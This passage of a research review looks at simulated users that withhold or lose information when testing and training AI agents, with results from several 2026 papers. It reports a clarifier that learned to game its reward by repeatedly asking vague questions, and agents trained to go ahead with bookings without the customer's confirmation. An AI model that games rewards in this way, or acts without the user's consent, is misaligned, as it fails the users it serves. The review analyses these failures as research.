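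$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\min(r_i^{\text{good}},1) - \min(r_i^{\text{bad}},1)\right].$$

If 75 of 100 personas reveal more than surface information to the considerate agent and 7 do so to the bad one, the contrast is 0.68. A simulator that tells both agents everything scores 0, as does one that tells them nothing. To identify simulators that are too open, a second measure counts how often the user reveals core items to the bad agent.

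| Simulator | Contrast, Chinese | Contrast, English | Core items revealed to the bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.09 | 0.14 | 32–37% |
| Same model after training | 0.53 | 0.68 | 3–4% |
| GPT-5.3, prompted | 0.49 | 0.60 | 4–8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 0.27 | 0.37 | 19% |

The figures after training are for the best saved version of the model in each language; another saved version of the Chinese model reached only 0.37. Prompted GPT-5.3 did nearly as well as the trained model, so training isn't the only way to get this behaviour.

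The synthetic conversations account for almost all of the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained three smaller Chinese models on different data, and the contrast was 0.61 with synthetic conversations alone, 0.52 with both synthetic and real ones, and 0.08 with real ones alone. The model has thus learned the rule that produced its training data, which is not the same as learning how people disclose.

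The researchers tested whether the trained simulator still needed its instructions by removing the labels that assign each item a depth, a gate and a way of covering it up. They kept the items, the anti-goals and the general policy of opening up gradually. Removing the labels only at test time lowered a trained model's contrast by 0.022, while GPT-5.3's fell from 0.60 to 0.36.

Training new models without the labels also lowered the contrast only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62 for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 0.65 to 0.60 for a 122-billion-parameter one. However, 95% of the inventories still listed the items from shallowest to deepest, so an item's position could still have indicated its depth to a model.

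### Order-preserving and scale-stable simulators

A developer who replaces one simulated user with another needs to know whether the old and new test results are comparable. Liu and colleagues propose two criteria. A simulator is order-preserving if its ranking of the agents has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the reference ranking. It is scale-stable if no agent's score changes detectably.

They tested 12 agents in English on 100 personas, once with each of seven simulator set-ups, making 8,400 conversations. The reference was the trained simulator behind the published leaderboard. Running it a second time with a new random seed gave a rank correlation of 0.986 and moved no agent by more than one place. The other five set-ups compare with the reference as follows:

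| Simulator | Rank correlation | Agents whose score shifted | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 122 billion parameters, with gate labels | 0.993 | 0 of 12 | +0.032 |
| Trained, 122 billion, without labels | 0.888 | 0 of 12 | +0.062 |
| Trained, 35 billion, with labels | 0.853 | 0 of 12 | +0.022 |
| Trained, 35 billion, without labels | 0.923 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.972 | 12 of 12 | +0.521 |

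Only the larger model with labels meets both criteria. Liu and colleagues also compared the trained models with and without the labels. At both sizes, removing the labels moved at least one agent three places in the ranking, although no score changed detectably. They conclude that the ranking depends on the gate.

This conclusion seems too strong. The one-place margin of error comes from running the same simulator twice. It doesn't include variation between training runs, which may account for some of the three-place movement. At 35 billion parameters, the model without labels also matched the reference better than the model with them. Liu and colleagues accept that a shift in the ranking doesn't show which version is more accurate.

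When prompted GPT-5.1 simulated the user, all 12 scores went up, but no agent moved by more than two places in the ranking. The scores probably rose because this simulated user was more open with every agent, which gave each one more personal material to respond to. Conversations reached core items up to 93% more often, and agents earned deep trust up to 83% more often. A comparison of rankings can't detect this failure, because the order stays the same if every score rises by about the same amount.

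This matters when a developer tests a new agent with the prompted simulator and compares its score with older ones. On the published English leaderboard, only 0.34 points separate first place from tenth, so an extra half-point could move a mediocre agent near the top.

The two criteria also have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues settled on them only after withdrawing an earlier conclusion about depth of disclosure. Both measure agreement with another simulator, which could rank the agents wrongly.

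How deeply a simulated user discloses does not separate good agents from bad ones very well. *CompanionBench* tested 28 agents in 20-turn conversations with 500 personas. On a scale from 0 (surface) to 2 (core), the average depth was between 0.96 and 1.43 for every agent in both languages tested. In English, GPT-5.4 made trust-earning replies in 43.3% of its turns and GPT-4o in only 12.3%, but their users reached similar average depths of 1.28 and 1.16.

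Across agents, depth correlated only weakly with the judges' overall score (0.25). The share of trust-earning replies correlated much more strongly with it (0.94), but one of the judges had also labelled the replies.

### Real people and the gate

Liu and colleagues applied the same labels to 999 real conversations with a Chinese companion service. People tended to reveal deeper things after the agent had opened the corresponding gate. When the researchers shuffled the agent's behaviour labels within each conversation to check the timing, early disclosures became more common than in the real order. The result held even when a bland reply took away only one level, and it became weak only when bland replies had no effect.

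The gate didn't predict the deepest layer a user would reach. When the judge labelled both sides of the conversation together, the regression coefficient between the share of trust-earning replies and the deepest layer reached was 0.490, but seeing a user open up may have made the agent's replies look better. When the judge labelled the two sides separately, the coefficient fell to 0.150, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. With an independent rating of the agent, it was 0.018.

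Some people tell an AI things they wouldn't tell another person. They may do so in the first message, before the agent has done anything to earn it, rather than step by step as in the ladder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate doesn't represent this.

The labels are also uncertain. When two language models classified 3,000 of the agents' replies, they chose the same class for 50.9%, with a κ of 0.427 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Five people also assigned a depth to 145 inventory items, with a κ of 0.344. Their majority choice matched the original label for 77% of surface items and 47% of mid items. For core items, which the top gate protects, it matched for 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

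The same five people saw a real and a simulated message as possible next messages in a real conversation. They mistook the simulated one for the real one 37.8% of the time, so they could often tell the difference. But they found the trained simulator more lifelike than prompted GPT-5.3 in 68.3% of judgements about whole conversations. All five belonged to the project team, and outside raters might judge differently.

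### Simulated patients who open up to good interviewers

Simulated patients for training therapists work on a similar principle, although here the one being tested is a person. The patient in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) becomes more open as a running score rises. After each of the trainee's messages, a language model gives marks from 0 to 2 for three aspects of empathy ($i_t$, $e_t$ and $r_t$) and for exploration ($x_t$), which means inviting the patient to say more. After $T$ messages the score is

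$$D_T = 0.2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(0.15 + i_t + e_t + r_t + 3x_t + \varepsilon_t\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a little random noise. Below 4.5 the patient is guarded. From 4.5 she shares personal matters, and from 10 she may bring up the most sensitive ones, such as suicidal thoughts. The weights are whole numbers that approximate a statistical model of nearly 2,000 hours of real therapy.

A message with full marks for exploration and none for empathy adds 1.23 to the score, so four such messages pass the first threshold. A neutral message adds only 0.03. Only the noise can lower the score, so a trainee who lectures the patient is not penalized, whereas in Liu and colleagues' design the level would fall.

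On the other hand, this simulated patient can't reveal the deeper facts by mistake, because the program leaves them out of the prompt until the score is high enough. Liu and colleagues' simulator has the whole inventory in its prompt, so it depends on the model to withhold information.

The researchers tested the design in 80 conversations with 20 clinicians and students. On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (highly open), the patient's disclosure rose from about 1 to about 2 over the first 80% of a session. A version without the score began at about 1.7 and stayed there.

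That version had all the sensitive topics in its prompt and no instruction to hold back, so the comparison was unfair. The researchers then told it to start guarded and open up gradually, and replayed the trainees' recorded messages. It still revealed sensitive material on 42% of turns, compared with 15% for the patient with the score. This suggests that telling a simulated patient to open up slowly works much less well than withholding the facts, at least with GPT-4o-mini, the only model they tried.

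The patient responded almost entirely to exploration. Each additional mark a trainee received for exploration was associated with a rise of 0.281 in disclosure, compared with 0.004 for empathy. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trainees and rated the patient's openness, so these results depend heavily on one model's ratings.

Participants didn't always notice that the patient was adapting. For Sam, a character designed to be guarded, they rated the version with the score as less adaptive than the one without it (2.7 versus 3.2 out of 5), although this difference could be due to chance. A patient who opens up at a believable pace may seem unresponsive in a conversation of about ten turns.

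*PatientAct* (2026) sets a separate trust threshold for each of the patient's memories. The patient reveals symptoms early but shares formative memories only after forming a lasting bond with the therapist. Before each reply, the program works out the patient's emotional reaction to what the therapist just said and chooses a behaviour that fits both the reaction and the current level of trust. If the therapist asks about something too soon, the patient resists. *MedConceal* (2026) covers medical consultations and bases its cases on questions that people asked doctors on Reddit. The clinician can see the patient's chart but not the patient's hidden concerns, which are available only to the simulator.

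All these patients have a reason to hold back, such as shame, fear or a bad experience with an earlier therapist. Liu and colleagues advise against using a gate like theirs for tasks such as booking a flight, where the customer has nothing to hide and trust isn't at stake. Exact-match release, which reveals an item only when the agent asks for it specifically, is a better fit for a customer like Rossi, who would be happy to talk about his thermostat.

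## When withheld information makes agents ask better questions

Exact-match release also changes which questions are worth asking a customer like Rossi. If the simulated user reveals its whole hidden goal unprompted, or in reply to any question, an agent in training can earn full reward without learning to identify what information it still needs. A user who holds each detail back until the agent asks for it should therefore train agents better. Several research groups have built training methods on this idea, but most have not compared it with training on users who disclose freely.

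### What a question gains

Information gain makes the argument precise. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hidden goal after the user answers a question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\big],$$

where $G$ is the hidden goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible goals have probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits.

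Suppose Rossi has three yes-or-no preferences about his new keyboard: whether it is full-size, whether it has clicky switches and whether it has a backlight. If the preferences are independent and each answer is equally likely, there are eight possible goals with a probability of 1/8 each, and the entropy is 3 bits. What a question gains then depends on how the user discloses things:

| The user's rule | Gain from "Anything else?" | Gain from "Do you want clicky switches?" |
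|---|---|---|
| Volunteers all three preferences at the start | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Answers "Anything else?" with everything | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Exact-match release | 0 bits | 1 bit |

With the first user, the agent knows everything before it asks. With the second, the vague question gains the agent three times as much as the specific one and requires no knowledge of keyboards, so an agent trained with this user has an incentive to ask only "Anything else?" The third user answers the vague question with "No, that's all" whatever Rossi wants, so the reply carries no information. The agent has to ask three specific questions, or one that names all three features.

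The formula includes the distribution of answers, which depends on the user, so the best question for a simulated user may not be the best one for a person. In Rossi's τ-bench run, for example, "Is there anything else to exchange?" would have been an excellent question. Exact-match release forces the agent to learn specific questions by removing the reward for vague ones, but this doesn't prove that vague questions are bad.

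Information gain also treats every preference as equally important. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* starts from a related quantity, the value of information:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ a question, $o$ the answer and $U(y)$ how well the result $y$ serves the user. The first term is the best result the agent can expect once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without it. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is worth more than asking about the food, even if both answers reduce uncertainty by the same number of bits.

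### An agent that learned to ask "Anything else?"

Deng and colleagues encountered the case in the second row of the table in practice. They added a separate model, a clarifier, to τ-bench agents. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the user a question.

Calculating the full information gain would mean considering every possible goal and every possible answer. During training, however, the program knows the true goal $G^*$, so the reward only measures how much more probable the exchange makes that goal:

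$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

$L$ is the number of words or word fragments in the goal, and the clarifier itself supplies the probabilities. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and settle any difference with a gift card. Asking how she would like to pay got the card number and earned 0.65. Asking her to confirm a size and colour she had already given earned −0.05, less than the 0 for asking nothing. The RPS interviewer's reward, the share of the remaining gap that an answer closes, has a similar purpose.

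In preliminary experiments, a cooperative prompt told the simulated user to reveal information gradually. The simulated user treated questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" as a cue to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The clarifier quickly learned to ask such questions repeatedly. This earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex tasks that called for precise questions, and the conversations repeated without making progress.

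Deng and colleagues then switched to a stricter simulated user for training. It answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gave information only when a question was specific and relevant. They kept the cooperative user for testing.

Of all the experiments discussed here, this one matches the incentive argument most closely, but the evidence is thin. Deng and colleagues describe the failure without figures, and they don't compare the success rates of clarifiers trained with the two users. What they do measure is the strictly trained clarifier against other clarifiers and against none. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, averaged over retail and airline tasks:

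| Clarifier | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the whole goal at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked fewer questions and got more out of them. The gain in success is small, but the last row shows that it could hardly have been larger, since this agent failed more than four in five tasks even with all the information. With only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, an improvement of 2.4 points could also easily be due to chance. But average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to about 27%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The clarifier trained on a language model's ratings did as well on retail tasks but much worse on airline ones (8.0%, compared with 17.3%),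 so questions that a judge rates highly don't necessarily bring out information the agent needs.

A strict user gives the agent false information if it says "No, that's all" while it still has something to reveal. A strict Rossi would say this without having mentioned his thermostat. An agent trained with him might learn to stop asking the one question that would have worked with a more forthcoming customer.

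### InfoPO's reward for useful replies

Deng and colleagues' reward needs the hidden goal. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, avoid this by measuring how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. They calculate the probability of the agent's actual next action twice, once with the reply in the conversation history and once with the reply replaced by "No information found":

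$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, o_t) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, \varnothing)\Big].$$

$h_t$ is the conversation before the reply, $o_t$ is the reply, $a_{t+1}$ is the next action and $L$ is the length of that action. If a customer gives an order number and the agent looks up that order, the lookup is much more probable with the reply than without it. The agent gets credit for the question that led the customer to give the number, even if it later fails the task.

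This credit matters most early in training, when many groups of attempts earn identical rewards and so give GRPO no learning signal. On τ²-bench, 76% of groups initially had identical rewards for one of the two models Kong and colleagues trained. InfoPO gives the information reward the most weight in such groups. As results within a group begin to differ, a gate shifts the weight towards task success.

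The formula can also reward vague questions, since a useful reply to "Anything else?" changes what the agent does next. Kong and colleagues checked which questions earned the most reward. Among the highest-rewarded tenth of turns, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic open ones. When the researchers removed the gate, generic questions became much more frequent. When they removed the reward for task success altogether, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score across their benchmarks fell from 0.46 to 0.31, not far above its score of 0.27 before training.

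These checks suggest that a reward for information has to be tied to finishing the task. They provide less evidence about the role of the simulated user, because some users in these benchmarks already disclosed information gradually, and Kong and colleagues did not repeat the training with one that answers every vague question in full.

### VagueBench's five rules

A prompt that tells the simulated user to be strict leaves a lot to the model's judgement. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed release rules for a test called VagueBench. They took 4,930 real requests to a commercial AI assistant, listed the aims and details in each (about six on average), and removed some to create vaguer versions. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business meal, at around $120 per person and preferably with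 a private room, but writes only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

The simulated user, played by the model GLM-5.1, has a list of the hidden items and follows five rules:

1. If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, the user reveals it. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" brings out the budget.
2. If a question matches nothing, the user deflects it with a reply such as "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers anything. "Any requirements for your meal?" matches only the occasion, so the user mentions the business meal but not the private room.
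4. The user reveals each item once. Asking for it again earns nothing.
5. If a question matches several items, the user reveals them all. "Which city and what occasion?" gets both answers.

Under the first three rules, the simulated user releases a detail only when a language model judges that the agent's question matches it exactly. What counts as a match isn't always obvious, since a real diner might well respond to "Any requirements for your meal?" by asking for a private room. The rules discourage vague questions, but the fifth allows an agent to collect everything at once by asking a long enough list of questions.

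Zhang and colleagues trained agents with DialogGRPO, which collects the simulated user's answers before training begins so that the agent doesn't need to talk to the simulated user during training. At each point in a conversation, GLM-5.1, which can see the hidden items, proposes several questions. The simulated user answers each one, and the program builds a map of possible conversations. A question's reward depends on how many new items it obtains and how complete the final answers are further along the map, with a small penalty for each extra turn. Training then makes the agent more likely to ask the questions with higher rewards at each point.

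The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer matches what the user wanted.

| Agent | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete | Items obtained per question | Coverage, very vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Prompted to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
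| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

A prompt made the agent ask questions far more often, but it asked almost as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Its questions were also no better. Both trained agents could tell vague requests from complete ones. Most of the improvement came from imitation alone, and DialogGRPO added a little more. The agent obtained less than one item per question, so it evidently hadn't learned to exploit the fifth rule by sending questionnaires.

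Better questions may not explain all of the rise in coverage. Coverage also rose on complete requests, where the trained agent seldom asked anything. It went from 0.58 to 0.74, about as much as the rise from 0.49 to 0.64 on requests that left out only the user's aim. Training must therefore have improved the final answers in some other way too. On very vague requests, coverage rose by 0.29, which is harder to explain without the questions.

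On AmbigQA, a separate collection of factual questions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%. The training carried over to these questions, but much less than one would expect from the VagueBench results. Zhang and colleagues think their gains are probably an upper bound, because the simulated user always clearly answers a matching question, while a person may answer only in part or change the subject.

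VagueBench shows that an agent can learn when to ask and what to ask by training with a simulated user that follows exact-match release. It doesn't show that the agent would have learned less from a more talkative user, because every training conversation used the same rules.

### Learning to ask about missing details

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* tried a similar approach on people. The assistant writes a description from which another model generates an image. The researchers took long descriptions of photographs, split each into details and hid 1 to 15 of them. A language model turned the remaining details into an ordinary request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

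The simulated user has the full description and is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks, one detail at a time, and to deflect open-ended questions. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, earns a reward equal to the share of hidden details that appear in its final description. The method can weight some details more than others, but the researchers weighted them all equally in training.

They trained two versions of the assistant. In both cases, it had to ask as many questions as there were hidden details. The patient user answered every question, while the impatient user could stop at any point. The number of questions $p$ that the impatient user would answer followed

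$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5},$$

where $B$ is the number of questions allowed. On average, this user answered roughly two-thirds of them.

The table shows the percentage of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new images.

| Test | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Patient user, fixed number of questions | 78.2 | 76.4 |
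| Impatient user, fixed number of questions | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| Impatient user, assistant decides when to stop | 61.9 | 57.7 |

Before training, the assistant recovered 14.8% without asking anything and 27.7% from a patient user. Training therefore barely changed how well it guessed but greatly improved what it learned by asking. The trained assistant beat the untrained one by 41 points with impatient users and by 38 points with a fixed number of questions.

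Training the assistant with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even when it was tested with impatient users. The researchers had expected this training to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. Their reward may have done little to encourage this, because it gave a major detail, such as a horse and buggy, no more weight than a minor one, such as a faint outline around the sign.

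The assistant also stopped asking questions too early when it could choose when to stop. With patient users, the patient-trained version asked about 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the impatient-trained version asked 4.8 fewer. Across the tests, recovery fell by 7 to 13 points when the assistant made this choice. This isn't surprising, because both versions trained with a set number of questions and were never rewarded for deciding well when to stop.

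#### What the simulated user gave away

The researchers checked 667 of the simulated user's answers to each version of the assistant. In 31% of its answers to the patient-trained version, the user gave two or more hidden details, despite the instruction to give one at a time. The assistant had asked specifically for 18% of the details it obtained, and had asked about the general topic for another 81%. The user volunteered the remaining 1%.

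In practice, the rule was looser than exact-match release, and the assistant learned to ask questions that suited it. For example, asking what is on the sign can get the horse, the buggy and the direction they face in a single answer. Unlike "Anything else?", this question requires the assistant to work out which part of the picture it knows too little about. This suggests that a simulated user doesn't have to withhold every detail to make an agent's questions more useful.

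#### The human study

The human study included 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Half the rounds used the untrained assistant and half used the patient-trained one. Nobody told the participants to withhold anything, but they left details out even with the photograph in front of them.

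| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between description and reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity between generated image and photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's questions improved the result about twice as much, and participants answered fewer of them. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17, so participants had more to read and write in total. The trained assistant's advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the researchers found no significant difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the questions.

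This is good evidence that practice with a simulated user who withholds details can teach an assistant to ask questions that help real people, at least when they are describing a picture. But the assistant was compared with one that had no practice with simulated users. To test whether the withholding caused the improvement, the researchers would have needed a third assistant, trained with a simulated user who shares details freely.

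### Training with users whose words go missing

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the idea that any simulated user who gets less across is a better teacher, as one who holds information back may be, and found that it usually fails. The paper comes from the group that built DRIFT-BENCH.

Telling a simulated user to be vaguer can also change its goal or behavior. Bao and colleagues therefore left the simulator unchanged and altered its messages before they reached the agent. They kept the opening message intact, split each later reply into sentences, and replaced each sentence with a marker reading "inaudible" with a probability of 0, 20% or 40%. In their example, a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and requests a refund to the original card. The agent receives the message with the marker in place of the order number.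 The simulated user still sees its own message in full and isn't told that anything is missing.

Bao and colleagues trained agents with GRPO at each level of masking and tested every agent at every level. The table shows success rates for the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-4B, on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings.

| Trained with | τ²-bench, nothing masked | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, nothing masked | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
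|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Nothing masked | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking lowered every agent's success, and training with masked users didn't make up for it. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with intact messages did best even when 40% of the sentences were missing. On ToolWOZ, the best agent trained at a fixed masking level was 2.5 points ahead, but three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing masking levels or raising the level gradually during training didn't produce a reliable gain either.

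#### Why asking more barely helped

On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues told agents that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that they should ask for a repeat before acting. Agents then asked five times as often after a masked message. With 40% of sentences masked, success rose 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell 1.2 points for one trained with intact messages, both within the noise.

To see what would have helped, the researchers copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed, and continued them in different ways:

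| Intervention | Gain over leaving the message masked |
|---|---|
| Restore the lost reply | 11.0 points |
| Make the agent ask for a repeat once, at that point | 4.5 points |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points |
| Make the agent ask whenever anything is masked | 1.3 points |

Asking once at the right moment helped more than asking every time. Many masked sentences don't matter to the task, and each unnecessary request uses up one of the agent's 16 turns. Of the 150 cases, 45 were later found to have wholly or partly wrong labels. In the other 105, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0, only about a quarter of the loss.

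The agent also had trouble telling which details it lacked. When Bao and colleagues asked it which booking details the customer hadn't provided, it listed 62–65% of the missing ones, but also 53–58% of the ones it had received. Naming the missing fields for the agent barely helped, so failing to recognise them wasn't the whole problem.

Asking for lost facts wasn't the main difficulty on τ²-bench either. When masking removed an order number, email address or similar identifier, the agent already asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of the missing identifiers eventually came out. Their loss explains only about one point of the 12.7-point drop caused by masking.

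Training with intact messages also made the agent more likely to act without the customer's confirmation. When masking removed the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time. As in the original τ-bench, the score does not depend on whether the agent gets confirmation.

#### How STAGPO changed the result

Bao and colleagues then changed how the agent learns from a conversation. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so in a failed booking, a sensible question about the date gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined the booking. Their method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), compares individual turns.

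Before each action, the agent writes a short note that the user can't see. It records what the task needs from the user, what is still missing and what the agent has tried so far. A program uses the note to find turns from different attempts at the same task that were in the same situation, such as having search results and knowing the area, type of food and party size but not the day. It then adds a second term to the credit for each of these turns:

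$$A_t = A^{\text{attempt}} + \frac{0.95^{\,T-t}R - \bar{G}}{\sigma}.$$

$A^{\text{attempt}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage. $R$ is the final reward, and $T-t$ is the number of turns left after this one, so quicker successes count for more. $\bar{G}$ is the average of $0.95^{\,T-t}R$ over the turns in the same situation, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task.

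Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so that $\sigma = 0.5$ and the usual advantage is +1 or −1. Three attempts reach the point where only the day is missing:

| What the agent does next | $0.95^{\,T-t}R$ | Usual advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day and succeeds three turns later | 0.86 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day and succeeds five turns later | 0.77 | +1 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
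| Books without the day and fails | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The turn that skipped the question gets twice the usual penalty. Other turns in the failed attempt get the extra penalty only if they also did worse than comparable turns elsewhere. This works even if the note is inaccurate, as long as the agent describes similar situations in the same way.

STAGPO starts from an agent that has first practised on 33 of its own successful conversations. This matters a good deal, because without the practice the smaller model reached only 67.1% on masked ToolWOZ tasks, below the 72.0% of ordinary GRPO. The fairest comparison is therefore between agents that all had the same practice. The table shows their success on ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences masked:

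| Model and method | Trained with nothing masked | Trained with 40% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, GRPO | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, STAGPO | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, STAGPO | 80.8% | 81.5% |

Training on masked messages with ordinary GRPO made both models worse at handling them. With STAGPO, the same training improved the smaller model by 3.9 points and the larger one by 0.7, though the larger model's figures come from single runs. Bao and colleagues conclude that STAGPO makes this training worthwhile. Their results support this for the smaller model, but for the larger one the safer conclusion is that STAGPO prevents the decline seen with GRPO.

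The benefit seems to come from comparing turns, not from the notes themselves. When the smaller model wrote the same notes but trained with ordinary GRPO, it scored 60.1%. The STAGPO agent asked more questions than agents trained by other methods from the same starting point, but it needed fewer replies from the user and ran out of turns less often. The benefit is less certain on τ²-bench, where the smaller model, after the same initial practice, reached 40.6% with STAGPO and 39.6% with GRPO.

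### Withheld or lost

An agent lacks information it needs both when a user withholds a fact and when a user's words get lost, but it should ask different questions in each case.

| | The user withholds a fact | The user's words get lost |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has said | Nothing about it | The fact, and assumes the agent knows it |
| What the agent sees | No sign that anything is missing | A marker where the sentence was |
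| Result of "Could you repeat that?" | Nothing new | Possibly everything that was lost |
| Result of a specific question | The fact | The fact, unless it gets lost again |

Masking rewards general requests, which are useless under exact-match release. An agent that reads "inaudible" can ask for a repeat without working out that the customer may have a budget or a second item to exchange. So Bao and colleagues' results don't contradict the incentive argument or what Deng and colleagues saw with their cooperative user. They do count against the broader idea that an agent will learn to ask well from any user who conveys less information. How the user responds to the agent's questions matters more than how much information is missing.

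Bao and colleagues leave silent omissions to future work. A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one with a simulated user who answers "Anything else?" in full and one with a simulated user who follows exact-match release. It would then test both copies with each kind of simulated user and with people. Deng and colleagues had both kinds of simulated user but reported success rates only for the clarifier trained with the exact-match user.

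## How closely simulated users resemble people

A simulated user can follow its disclosure rule exactly and still write in a way that no customer would. The realism gap is the measured difference between simulated users and people in the same kind of conversation. People also differ from one another, so researchers need to know how much two groups of people would differ on the same scale.

### People and simulators on the same 165 tasks

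For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave them the instructions that τ-bench normally gives to the simulated user. Each participant played the customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then answered a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Models also answered the survey questions about the human conversations.

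The User-Sim Index summarises the comparison as a number from 0 to 100, the average of six parts:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ cover communication style, information, clarification and reaction to errors. Each averages several features that a program counts in the user's messages, such as the share containing a polite word. If a feature has a rate of $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, its Dice score is

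$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. This gives a similarity score of $100 \times 30.6/64.3$, or about 48, where 30.6 is twice the lower rate and 64.3 is the sum of the two rates. A simulator that matches the human rate scores 100, and one with twice or half the human rate scores 67.

ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with people. The tasks fall into five bands of difficulty, and

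$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are in band $b$ and $\hat{p}$ is the success rate there. MAE is the mean absolute error between the model's survey answers and the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table converts all six parts to scores out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of the 31 models.

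| Part | What it compares | People with people | Best simulator on this part | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Length, politeness, dashes, repetition | 87.4 | 60.8 | 45.1 |
| Information | Early detail, ID numbers per message | 97.9 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
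| Task outcomes | Agent's success in each difficulty band | 91.9 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Whole index | | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

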